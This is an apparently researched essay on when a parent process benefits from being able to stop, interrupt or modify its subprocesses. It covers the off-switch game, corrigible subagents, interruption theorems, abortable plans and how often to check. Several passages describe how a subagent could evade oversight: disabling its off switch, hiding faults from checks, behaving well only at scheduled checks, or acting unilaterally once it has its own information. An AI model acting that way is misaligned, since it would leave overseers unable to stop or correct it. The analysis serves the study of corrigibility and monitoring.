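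The first commenter was not worried about side effects that the parent hasn't priced, because a mind that understands what it is doing will notice a new side effect and promptly price it. Harms mostly agreed but thought that some side effects take more effort to price than to avoid. For example, it may be intractable for an AI to price damage to its reputation, because human civilisation responds to what the AI does in complex and chaotic ways. He would rather have the AI be overly cautious by default and think through the exceptions one by one. This is a constraint with some forward-checking, so the market still has to be combined with the method it was supposed to improve on.

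Harms said that the market idea made him expect fewer hard constraints in practice. The reply was that hard constraints had only been an illustration of the concept, and that the equivalent in a market would be ways of dividing up property rights that suit many different goals. In the robot example, the price of 4 and a firm limit of four hours for the first subprocess produce exactly the same result. But if conditions change, such as when a robot breaks, the price can adjust, while someone would have to rewrite the limit.

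Human firms offer a little evidence. The first commenter claimed that firms rarely pass prices on to their own departments, and that doing so greatly improves decisions and profits. For example, a couch that takes up 4 square metres of a 4,000 square metre warehouse should bear 0.1% of the cost of running the warehouse. Most firms may be missing an easy profit, or it may be that setting thousands of internal prices costs more than it saves and that telling someone to move the couch is usually good enough. A firm with neither internal prices nor close supervision tends to give each department some rough substitute for profit to aim at, so Goodhart's law applies again.

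### Parts chosen for their virtues

With both constraints and prices, the parent sets the terms. plex thinks that a parent can sometimes give this up if it selects subprocesses that value the right things for themselves, such as honesty, transparency, concern for others and corrigibility. Such a subprocess doesn't want to interfere with the parent and doesn't need limits from it.

One reason to prefer this is that close management seems to make subagents weaker. plex reports noticing this in surprisingly many ways, and offers an explanation. To keep a subagent away from a small set of thoughts or actions, its manager has to block a much larger set. The subagent's routines then fail so often and so unpredictably that it can't build more complicated routines on top of them. For example, a person who has learned never to think about money would struggle to shop, plan a holiday or choose a job.

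This explanation is plausible, but the observation behind it is informal and has an obvious alternative explanation. Managers usually watch most closely the people they trust least. If closely managed subagents do worse, it may be partly because they were managed closely for already doing badly. A fair test would give similar subagents different amounts of freedom.

Management can also make an agent stronger. A commenter pointed out that someone whose family makes them eat healthily may have more energy for everything else. plex accepted that a restriction can be good when it agrees with what the agent wants, especially if the agent chose it, but thought that constantly straining against one usually does more harm than good.

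Trust changes how a parent stops and modifies its subagents more than constraints or prices do. In plex's comparison, a manager can modify a managed agent without giving it a real chance to refuse, while an unmanaged agent decides for itself about changes to its own thinking. So a parent that wants to modify a trusted subagent has to ask. But plex's list of virtues includes corrigibility, and a subagent chosen for it will stop when asked and accept changes. The parent can no longer force the subagent, but it keeps most of the benefit of being able to. On this reading, plex proposes to select subagents that already have this disposition and rely on it, which does not contradict Harms's claim about agent-like parts.

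Before it hands over work, the parent must be able to tell an honest subagent from one that only appears honest. If it chooses badly, it can only try to persuade the subagent or stop it. People who trust their babysitter don't install cameras, but they would still want to be able to fire the babysitter.

Another commenter noted that "managed" can suggest more active control than there is, since many processes, such as the heartbeat, serve a larger goal only because selection shaped them that way. This blurs the line between management and trust, and plex accepts the point, describing the two as ends of a spectrum.

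### Parts that the parent did not choose

A parent can select subagents for their virtues only if it controls which subagents arise. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that conflicting parts are the default in a mind and may be inevitable. He argues that a mind with limited evidence about a complicated area will form many partial patterns rather than a set of complete theories. Each pattern predicts some things and not others, and where their predictions conflict, the patterns in effect compete. Byrnes thinks the same must happen with desires, because they are about the same complicated world.

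If he is right, the mind may have no separate process that holds the terminal goal and can switch everything else off. A desire that loses the bidding is stopped for now, but it is still there and may win tomorrow. Someone who wants both to go to bed early and to stay up reading doesn't get rid of either desire by giving in to the other.

An objector worried that only evolution can make such a system work. Evolution could try out millions of birds and adjust the strength of each desire until the result was good enough for a fixed environment. People now live in a different environment, and some freeze their credit cards in blocks of ice to stop themselves from spending money. The objector expected much worse failures in an AI that changes its own design. Byrnes accepted that people might be unable to use evolution's tricks safely, but he thought designers can't avoid dealing with conflict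 between parts.

In the objector's credit card example, the person who wants to save can't delete the desire to shop and doesn't want to spend every evening resisting it. Freezing the card in ice slows spending, which leaves time to reconsider. The desire to save has therefore limited what the desire to shop can do, in advance and without monitoring, although it is not that desire's parent and has no general authority over it. A power weaker than command can apparently achieve some of the same results, at least against a part that didn't anticipate the constraint.

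In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks how a whole should treat parts like these. He wants a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, as a company is made of departments and people. He wants it to describe the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not be enough, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also represent conflict between levels, including cases where the whole becomes more of an agent at the expense of its parts. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict from war and gambling but had no common mathematics for it.

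Kulveit thinks people differ in how they handle their own parts. Some suppress many of their motivations, which he calls an "internal dictatorship", and people sometimes try to delete a part. He aims for relationships in which everyone wins and his desires "trust the whole". He would like to be able to express in the mathematics what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

The whole can be kind in this sense and still have the power to stop its parts, just as a government can have a police force and still treat people well. But a desire sophisticated enough to expect deletion has a reason to hide, so a whole that wants its desires to be open has a reason to delete them rarely.

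Kulveit also distinguishes being the larger agent from being the stronger one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency of its own, but its members are far more capable than it is. The society can expel members but can do little else to them. They existed before it did and will be fine without it, unlike a coffee process that someone's need for caffeine has just created.

### Bargaining and its price

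In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, extends the idea of parts with their own interests by treating a mind's goals as subagents that know their situation and want to preserve themselves. One of these subagents wants to make the mind's goals more systematic, and it has to bargain with the others about this. Even a simple subagent can keep a lot of influence among much cleverer ones if it secured that influence early enough. Ngo's example is his own childhood goals, which still affect what he does. He compares the arrangement to the United States, which began as a coalition and has balanced states' rights against central power ever since.

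Ngo later gave a reason why such a mind shouldn't just add up what its parts want. Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they have, and they value every extra slice as much as the last. They want to form a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight, even slightly, gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny bribe could sway it. They could toss a coin to decide whose weight should be larger, but the loser would then gain by breaking the agreement.

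A commenter replied that two people who valued cake in this way would be happy to give all of it to whoever was cheaper to supply. Each could expect more cake on average, even though one would end up with none. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers, but he thought the arrangement would encourage the two people to lie about the costs, and that whoever got no cake would still want to back out.

He therefore looks for procedures in which each part does best by acting honestly, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. For actions, he suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan, and the winner receives whatever reward the plan earns. In the case of the two four-hour tasks, if the four hours were sold as a single block, the subagent with the task worth 10 would outbid the one with the task worth 9, and nobody in charge would have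 to compare the tasks.

The subagent that loses the auction still has to stop. It has some reason to accept this if it expects to win later auctions, and much less if this was its only chance. The auction replaces the person who would choose between the subagents, but something still has to enforce the result.

Ngo acknowledges this weakness and asks what would make an agreement between subagents binding without outside enforcement. A later version of the mind may find that an earlier version made a foolish promise and feel enormous pressure to break it. He tentatively answers that a mind that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now, so minds might settle on keeping them. He thinks this is not implausible and wants to find out whether it is true.

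Modifying subagents is harder still. Ngo takes up the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organisational rot, in which the divisions within an organisation gradually break down and it stops working well. A mind in which every subagent has a say in every decision seems especially likely to rot. Ngo suggests either drawing clear boundaries around what each subagent may decide or reorganising the subagents from time to time. But if the reorganisation comes from the top, the subagents find it hard to trust that it will serve their interests. So a coalition does need to be able to modify its parts, and the standing that it gives them is what makes this difficult. (One commenter was more optimistic and suspected that subagents which get a proper say spend less effort on finding ways round the boundaries.)

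A subgoal can also be hard to remove because other things depend on it, even if it doesn't resist removal. Ngo compares early goals to the genes for chlorophyll in plants. The genes do nothing to prevent their replacement, but so many later genes depend on them that it is very hard to find a replacement that doesn't break something. Similarly, someone who took up running to lose weight may now have most of their friends at the running club. The original reason has gone, and they wouldn't mind giving up running itself, but a lot of other things would have to change.

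Ngo concludes from this that one can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence on its culture. Others in the discussion disagreed, since many people do a job for years without ever coming to love it. Another commenter replied that unhelpful subgoals usually get dropped, as unhelpful employees get fired, and that the ones that stay are like employees who are hard to dismiss. This commenter thought that if a company's founders could press a button that prevented its goals from drifting, at no cost, they should press it. Another critic objected to Ngo's whole proposal, arguing that a single agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. It would behave like a coalition without being built as one, and could presumably still prevent its goals from drifting, but its parts would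 have to trust it to go on listening.

Much of this disagreement depends on where the parts came from. In a comment on his own post, Ngo reported that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had persuaded him that he was conflating two ideas. One is that a mind has obligations to agents that already exist, and the other is that large agents grow by merging smaller ones rather than by starting new subagents from the top. Ngo mainly meant the first. Harms's claim is about the parts a goal-seeking process uses to do its work, and the clearest examples are parts it started itself. A childhood ambition has some claim on the adult who still has it, and bargaining with it may be fairer and more effective than suppressing it. But it is much harder to see what the caffeine process owes the coffee process, or why it should have built one that would want to negotiate.

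## When the power to stop or change a subprocess is worth having

Suppose a subprocess has a plan that is worth +10 to its parent with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the parent leaves it alone, the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the parent can recognise a bad plan and stop it before it has any effect, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the power to stop adds 4.

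But the parent may misjudge. Say it mistakes good plans for bad ones, and bad for good, with the same probability e. A good plan then survives with probability 1 − e, and a bad one slips through with probability e, so the expected value is

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, so a parent that is wrong more often than that would do better to leave the subprocess alone.

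Stopping usually costs something too, such as wasted materials. If each stop costs c, the parent pays it with probability 0.4(1 − e) + 0.6e = 0.4 + 0.2e, and using the power is worthwhile only while

e < (4 − 0.4c) / (10 + 0.2c).

If stopping a plan loses 1 unit of value, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.35, and if it loses 5, the threshold falls to about 0.18. At a loss of 10, even a parent that never makes mistakes gains nothing, because stopping a bad plan loses as much as letting it run.

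The threshold also depends on how good the subprocess is. If nine plans in ten are good, leaving it alone is worth 8, and a parent that can stop plans without penalty has to be wrong less than 10% of the time to improve on that. If the rare bad plans lose 50 instead of 10, the threshold goes back up to about 36%, so supervising a reliable subprocess is useful mostly for stopping very harmful plans.

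These thresholds assume that the parent acts on every suspicion, but it could stop only the plans it is sure are bad. In the original example, a parent that never stops a good plan and catches one bad plan in ten gets 6 − 0.9 × 4 = 2.4, which is better than the 2 it would get by stopping nothing. A poor judge can benefit from the power as long as it knows when its judgement is poor. If it doesn't trust its judgement at all, it can leave the power unused and lose nothing, unless adding the power took a lot of resources or the subprocess behaves differently because of it.

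### Interrupting a plan halfway

A parent often learns that a plan is bad only after the plan has started. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proved that under certain conditions, being able to interrupt a subprocess never makes a parent do worse. They worked in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, and they called their subprocesses *options*. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions, and a termination condition that gives the probability of ending in each state. For example, an option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and end once the door is open. The termination condition can include a time limit, like the one on Rohin Shah's post-writing.

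The parent is a policy μ that picks an option, lets it run until it ends, and then picks another. Two quantities matter in each state s:

- Q(s, o) is the total reward the parent can expect if it continues with option o until o ends, and follows μ after that.
- V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it chooses afresh, using μ.

Now let the parent cut an option off wherever Q(s, o) < V(s), meaning wherever carrying on is worth less than choosing again. Call the new policy μ′ and its values V′. The interruption theorem is that

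V′(s) ≥ V(s) for every state s,

and that V′(s) is strictly greater wherever there is some chance that the parent will interrupt.

The proof starts with a parent that can interrupt only the option it is running now and then goes back to μ. Runs without an interruption are unchanged, and in runs with one, the parent gets V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). So one interruptible option followed by μ is at least as good as μ. Repeating this argument indefinitely for the later options makes every option interruptible without lowering the value at any step.

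In one of their examples, a program has to cross a two-dimensional space in as few steps as possible. Each of its seven options heads straight for a landmark. If the program follows each option until it reaches the landmark, the best route takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt an option and switch to another before reaching the landmark, it cuts the corners and needs 474. The best possible route, found by ignoring the landmarks and planning every tiny movement, takes 425. Interruption therefore removed about 72% of the extra steps that came from planning with landmarks, and it needed very little extra computation.

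This strongly supports Harms's design rule, even when the options have good goals. For example, heading for a landmark is a sensible subgoal, but the process should change course before reaching it.

The conditions are demanding, though. The parent has to have the true values of continuing and of choosing again, as if e = 0 in the first example. Comparing them has to take little computation, as it does here because the parent has already computed both values while planning. And an option is only a rule for acting, so it can't anticipate an interruption and hurry to finish first, as a subagent might.

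### What a stop leaves behind

In another example from Sutton and colleagues, a program has to move a mass from position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1, and another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to position 2. Without interruption, the mass has to nearly stop at 1 and then speed up again, and the whole trip takes over 200 steps. If the program can interrupt the first option, it switches to the second while the mass is still moving and finishes in 121 steps.

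In that case the half-finished plan left something useful behind, namely speed, but other half-finished plans leave a mess. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines telling an AI to paint a car pink. The AI starts by building tiny machines that copy themselves and will eventually do the painting. When someone presses the shutdown button, the AI switches off as it should, but the machines may go on copying themselves and painting.

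An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that it could make all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves at any time. The button works only because of how the AI planned before anyone pressed it. A parent process that sees the machines spreading can't add this ability afterwards by improving the AI's off-switch.

In the first example in this section, a stopped plan was worth zero. Suppose instead that a bad plan has already done half its damage, −5, by the time the parent stops it. A parent that never misjudges then gets 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so the power to stop is worth 2 instead of 4. Making the plan abortable would restore the other 2, but the subprocess would have to prepare for this with every plan, including the good ones. That is worth doing only if the preparation reduces the value of each plan by less than 2.

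The subprocess also has to be willing to build machines that can be stopped. A car-painter whose only goal is pink cars has no reason to make its machines self-destruct on command, and some reason not to, because someone might give the command. The parent could design the painter to include this feature or forbid it to build machines that copy themselves. It has to do so before the plan starts, so for plans like this the power to stop isn't enough on its own.

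### Changing a subprocess instead of ending it

A parent that can only stop a subprocess sometimes has to throw away good work. Imagine that the stair-builder from Demski and Garrabrant's example has spent 6 hours measuring the house and drawing an oak staircase, and then finds that there isn't any oak. A pine staircase would be worth 7. Building one takes 10 hours from scratch or 4 hours from the existing drawings, and each hour costs 0.5. The parent's choices from here are:

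| What the parent does | Further cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the builder keep looking for oak | at least 0 | 0 or less |
| Stops the builder | 0 | 0 |
| Stops it and starts a new pine builder | 5 | 2 |
| Changes its goal from oak to pine | 2 | 5 |

The 6 hours already spent are worth 3, so changing the goal is worth 3 more than starting again. If there had been plenty of oak, the power to change the goal would have been worth nothing.

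However, a changed subprocess might carry over assumptions that no longer fit. The drawings may rely on the strength of oak, and a pine staircase built from them might collapse. If the result were worthless with probability q, changing the goal would still be better than starting again as long as q is below 3/7, or about 0.43. That probability would be high for Merton's officials, who had come to value the rules for their own sake. A parent with subprocesses like that may do better to replace them, even though it loses everything they had learned.

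Researchers in *goal reasoning* study programs that manage their own goals. Such a program can form a goal, select one to work on, monitor whether it is still useful, change it or delegate it. A common change is to make the goal more general. For example, the goal of building an oak staircase might become building a staircase of any material, which a builder without oak can still do.

Either the builder or its parent could make the change. If the builder has the instruction "use pine if there is no oak", it can change its own plan at once, but somebody must have foreseen the shortage. Otherwise the builder reports that it can't find a plan, and the parent gives it an easier goal. This takes longer, because the builder has to fail first, but it works with almost any kind of builder and for problems the instructions don't cover.

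Another reason to leave such changes to the parent is that a subprocess able to relax its own goal can always succeed by relaxing it far enough. The stair-builder, for example, might count a ladder as a staircase. Only the parent has the goal that the staircase was meant to serve, so it can better assess which substitutes are acceptable.

### When a subprocess gains by waiting

Unlike the subprocesses considered so far, a subagent could disable its off switch, so it matters whether keeping the switch serves the subagent's own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It wants whatever is good for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for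 the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the average of U over the good cases only, and the robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its next best choice:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

With the numbers from the start of this section, waiting is worth 6, acting immediately is worth 2 and switching off is worth 0, so Δ is 4, the same as the value of the power to stop for the parent. Since the robot and the human have the same goal, the switch is equally valuable to both.

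Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, Δ, the robot's expected gain from letting the human decide, is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should still wait, because the human will stop it only if the action is bad.

This changes if the human makes mistakes. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting, and loses if there is any chance that the human will choose wrongly. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch, because the car's decisions about driving are much more reliable than the toddler's.

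To cover the cases in between, let h(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and suppose that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean m and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² × E[h′(U)] − |m| × P(C),

where h′ is the slope of h, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's decisions were random, like lightning striking the robot. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human is clearly more likely to allow better actions. The robot should wait if the first term is larger.

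The human in this model makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that she allows an action is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's worth and β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 10, she misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth +30 or −30 only about 5% of the time. That would help a parent that mainly needs to prevent disasters. But the assumption may fail for a subprocess whose worst plans are also its most complicated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption, along with the bell curve, and shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

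Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a subprocess as uncertain as possible, so that it always waits, makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it could produce, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their model the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

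### When the subprocess knows something its parent does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. But parents often delegate to subprocesses that will learn things the parents don't know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side its own information and finds that the robot should sometimes act without asking the human first, even if the human is perfectly rational, both have exactly the same goal, and asking takes no time or effort.

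In their simplest example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

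| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. The human can't tell which code she is being asked about. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. She is on version 2.0 half of the time, so always waiting is worth 1 on average.

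Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking, and waits only if the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The code runs in every case except the one where it would crash, so the policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best the two can do without talking.

The human did worse with a veto over everything because she had to refuse all code on version 1.0 to prevent the crash. When the assistant handles the legacy code itself, she can't prevent a loss of 1, but the assistant gains the 3 she would have refused.

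"Needs" is therefore too strong if it means that a parent always does best by keeping a veto over every step. But the assistant in this example has information it isn't passing on. If it could tell the human which code it had, she could approve the two good combinations and refuse the others, for a value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The assistant could then always wait for her decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything the other knows, or the other can tell it everything, there is a best policy in which that side makes all the decisions.

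Partial improvements in information or communication have less predictable effects. In a variant of the example, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by always waiting, and the result is worth 1. If she can see the whole version number, the best policy is worth 4/3, but the assistant runs one of its two kinds of code without asking. The human is better informed and better off, yet the assistant defers to her less. Extra communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. A parent that wants to be asked more often therefore can't rely on slightly better information or slightly better progress reports.

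The file-deletion game is harder to apply to Harms's claim because it has only one step. The assistant either waits for permission or takes an action that the human can't interrupt. In longer tasks, a subprocess can start without permission while its parent keeps the ability to stop it. For example, the coffee process can switch on the kettle without permission, and the caffeine process can still stop it before the water boils. The parent can then stop its subprocesses without constantly supervising them, as Harms wants. The game's result counts mainly against requiring subprocesses to get permission first. It counts against the power to stop them only when a step finishes before anyone can react, which may well be the case when a computer runs the wrong code.

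Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by changing the assistant's objective so that no gain from the task can outweigh deference. Such an assistant always waits, whatever it or the human knows. In the file-deletion example, this would lose 3/4 if the assistant stayed silent. But Nayebi's assistant can send messages and also gives truthfulness more weight than the task, so the human could get the full 2 if the assistant reports which code it has.

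Nayebi also proves that an assistant can defer in this way and still do more harm than good on average. For example, waiting for approval doesn't prevent harm if the human approves everything. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes, among other things, that the human switches the assistant off whenever she should expect the action to do more harm than good. This would be hard for a parent process that delegated the work because it was short of time.

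### Leaving settled plans alone

A parent can also stop its subprocesses too readily. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) gives a reason for leaving plans alone. He treats intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans that help people organise what they do over time and with others. For example, someone who has decided to take the five o'clock train can arrange for a friend to meet them at the station and stop thinking about the journey. If they reconsidered every ten minutes, they would get less done, and the friend couldn't rely on them.

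In a later paper, *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that people mostly rely on habit, rather than a fresh decision, for when to reconsider a plan. Leaving a plan alone can be rational because the habit is a good one. He limits this defence to avoid endorsing anything like "rule-worship", which means following a rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. For example, a habit of not reconsidering doesn't give the traveller a good reason to walk to the station after hearing that the train has been cancelled.

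This makes c, the loss from each stop, larger than it looks. If three other subprocesses have each done work worth 1 that depends on the coffee arriving, calling off the coffee loses 3, not counting the wasted trip. In the first example, a loss of 3 lowers the highest acceptable error rate from 0.4 to about 0.26.

Bratman's case is about one agent's attitude to its own plans, so it supports stability in the parent more directly than resistance in the subprocess. But mild resistance from a subprocess can help too. Suppose that whenever the parent orders a stop, the subprocess asks "are you sure?", and the parent judges the plan again from scratch. The subprocess stops only if both judgements agree. With an error rate of 0.3, one judgement gives the parent an average of 3, while two give it

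6 × (1 − 0.3²) − 4 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 3.4.

The parent now lets more bad plans through, but it stops far fewer good ones, and in this example good plans are more common. With an error rate of 0.4, where stopping had become pointless, asking again raises the value from 2 to about 2.5. So a subprocess that objects once and then obeys can be better than one that stops instantly. But the gain relies on the second judgement being independent of the first, and people who ask themselves the same question twice tend to give the same answer. Asking again would also do harm if bad plans lost much more than good plans gained.

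Tileworld is a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear at a speed the experimenter sets. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment can be an effective strategy.

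Martha Pollack repeated and extended this work in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Her agents also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and they scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time an agent takes to move one unit of distance. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

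More committed agents tended to do better, although beyond a certain point more commitment made no difference. The gap between the most and the least committed agent was small when the world changed slowly, grew as it sped up, and then shrank again. On average, the most committed agent never did worse than the least committed, but the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has plenty of time, so thinking too much does little harm. As the world speeds up, each pause does more harm. But in a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few of its tasks, so missing a better opportunity also does more harm.

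The Tileworld experiments are compatible with the interruption theorem because reconsidering takes less work in the theorem. The parent there has already worked out what each choice is worth and only has to compare two numbers. The Tileworld agent that was always ready to change its plans did worse because it had to stop and think, and the world changed while it did so. The experiments therefore show that it can be a mistake to keep reconsidering whether to stop, but they don't show that it is a mistake to have the ability to stop.

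They also don't include an agent that could never drop a plan. Pollack's strategy ignores options that conflict with the current plan, but an override lets through those that look important enough. Even her most committed agents could therefore change course, though they had less use for that power than the others did.

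## Whether a parent can stop what it does not watch

Some reasons for stopping a subprocess don't depend on how it is doing. When the caffeine process finds tea in the cupboard, it can call off the coffee trip without knowing whether the trip is going well. But if the coffee process has gone wrong, and is searching the same empty cupboard for the third time, the parent finds out only by looking or by getting a report. Harms's sentence therefore contains a tension, because the parent is supposed to stop subprocesses that go wrong, but avoiding babysitting means collecting less of the information that would prompt it to stop them.

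### How often to look

Suppose each check costs c, faults arrive at a rate of r per hour, and each fault does damage d per hour until the parent finds it. If the parent checks every T hours, it pays c/T per hour for checking. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours. The total cost per hour is then about

c/T + rdT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

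T = √(2c/(rd)).

With c = 1, r = 0.02 (one fault every 50 hours) and d = 4, the parent should check every 5 hours, which gives a total loss of 0.4 per hour. The loss would rise to 1.04 per hour with hourly checks and 0.85 with checks every 20 hours.

A rough estimate of the fault rate is enough for the parent to decide how often to check. If it estimates the rate at half the true value, it will check about every 7 hours instead of every 5, and its losses will rise by only 6%. Because the number of checks needed scales with the square root of the fault rate, a subprocess with a quarter as many faults still needs half as many checks.

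In this simple case the tension isn't serious, because the parent can ignore the subprocess most of the time and still find every fault within 5 hours. *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (Hansen, 1994) reaches a similar conclusion about programs that carry out plans: if sensing takes time or resources, the best rate is probably somewhere between checking after every action and never checking. Hansen's planner also varies the interval with the situation, checking more often when it needs to. A parent might likewise ignore the coffee process while that process looks for mugs, then watch it once the kettle is on.

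The formula assumes that damage builds up gradually and stops when the parent finds the fault. If a subprocess deletes the only copy of a file, all the damage D happens at once, and the loss per hour is c/T + rD. No checking schedule reduces rD, so the parent does best by never checking. In other cases, damage becomes permanent only after a delay. If the delay is 3 hours, a parent that checks every 5 hours will be too late for 40% of the faults.

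It also assumes that every check finds whatever is wrong. If each check has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, the average fault lasts 1.5T instead of T/2. The parent should then check about every 2.9 hours, and its costs rise from 0.4 to about 0.69. More frequent checks can partly make up for unreliable ones, but only if a later check might catch a fault that an earlier one missed. They don't help if a subagent hides its faults so well that no check would find them.

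A subagent that knows the schedule could also behave well only every fifth hour, when the parent checks. The parent can prevent this by checking at random times, which raises its lowest possible cost from 0.4 to about 0.57. That increase seems reasonable, but random checks work only if the subagent's misbehavior is visible when the parent looks.

### Checking steps before they happen

If a step is irreversible, the parent has to check it before the subprocess takes it. This is Harms's forward-checking, and he pointed out that it takes a great deal of work when several subprocesses run in parallel. Two steps that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, two cooks might each plan to roast something at six o'clock in a kitchen with one oven.

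Five subprocesses with ten options each have 100,000 possible combinations of options, but only 50 options to check if each subprocess is considered separately. At a thousandth of a second per check, checking every combination takes 100 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for checking the options separately. With ten subprocesses, there are ten billion combinations, which would take almost four months to check, while the 100 separate options would take 0.1 seconds.

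The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. If all five subprocesses announce their next steps, the parent has only one combination to check. But then they all have to wait for the slowest, and whenever one changes its plan, the parent has a new combination to check. If trouble arose only between two subprocesses at a time, 1,000 checks would be enough, because five subprocesses form ten pairs with 100 combinations each.

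Harms made his remark while restating Wentworth and Lorell's idea of limits built into a subgoal. He thought limiting subprocesses to "nice, local, reversible" changes would be especially useful when many of them work at once. If every step is local, steps that are safe separately are also safe together, so 50 checks can replace 100,000. The parent can also check afterwards and undo any damage when every step is reversible, so looking every few hours is enough.

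If subprocesses could do all their work in isolated, reversible steps, there would be very little tension between leaving them unsupervised and being able to stop them. But isolating every subprocess takes a lot of resources, and some steps can't be undone. The parent still has to check some steps before they happen, which is much easier if most steps don't need it.

### Planning the checks in advance

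A parent may also have reason to stop a subprocess because it has done enough. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, study *anytime algorithms*, which are programs that give a solution whenever they are stopped and a better one the longer they run. For example, a route planner might start with a rough route and keep shortening it. Something has to decide when to stop such a program and use the result.

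The simplest method is to fix the running time beforehand, which requires no monitoring. This works well if the program improves at a predictable rate; otherwise, checking its progress can help.

Suppose a search can run for one or two hours, and each hour reduces the parent's payoff by 2. After the first hour, the search has found a solution worth 10 half of the time and one worth 4 the other half. A second hour always brings the solution up to 10. If the parent doesn't look, its average payoff is 7 − 2 = 5 for one hour and 10 − 4 = 6 for two. If it looks after the first hour, it can stop with 8 when the solution is worth 10 and continue to get 6 when it is worth 4, for an average of 7. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the payoff by less than 1.

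Hansen and Zilberstein solve the general version. Let q be the quality of the solution at time t, U(q, t) what the solution is worth if the parent uses it then, and C the cost of a check. The parent chooses how much longer to run the program, Δ, and whether to look at the end of that time. If it stops without looking, it can expect

Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δ) × U(q′, t + Δ),

and if it looks and then decides again, it can expect

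Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δ) × V(q′, t + Δ) − C,

where the sums run over the possible new qualities q′, and V is the value of making the best choices from then on. Working backwards from the last possible moment gives the best choice for every time and quality. The parent can do all of this before the program starts, so during the run it only has to look up the answer. Depending on C, the best policy may involve many checks, a few, or none.

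As a shortcut, a parent can also let a program continue for as long as the next step alone is worth more than the time it takes. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this is optimal under fairly natural conditions, such as diminishing returns from running longer. But the parent would stop too early if the program made no visible progress for a while and then improved a lot.

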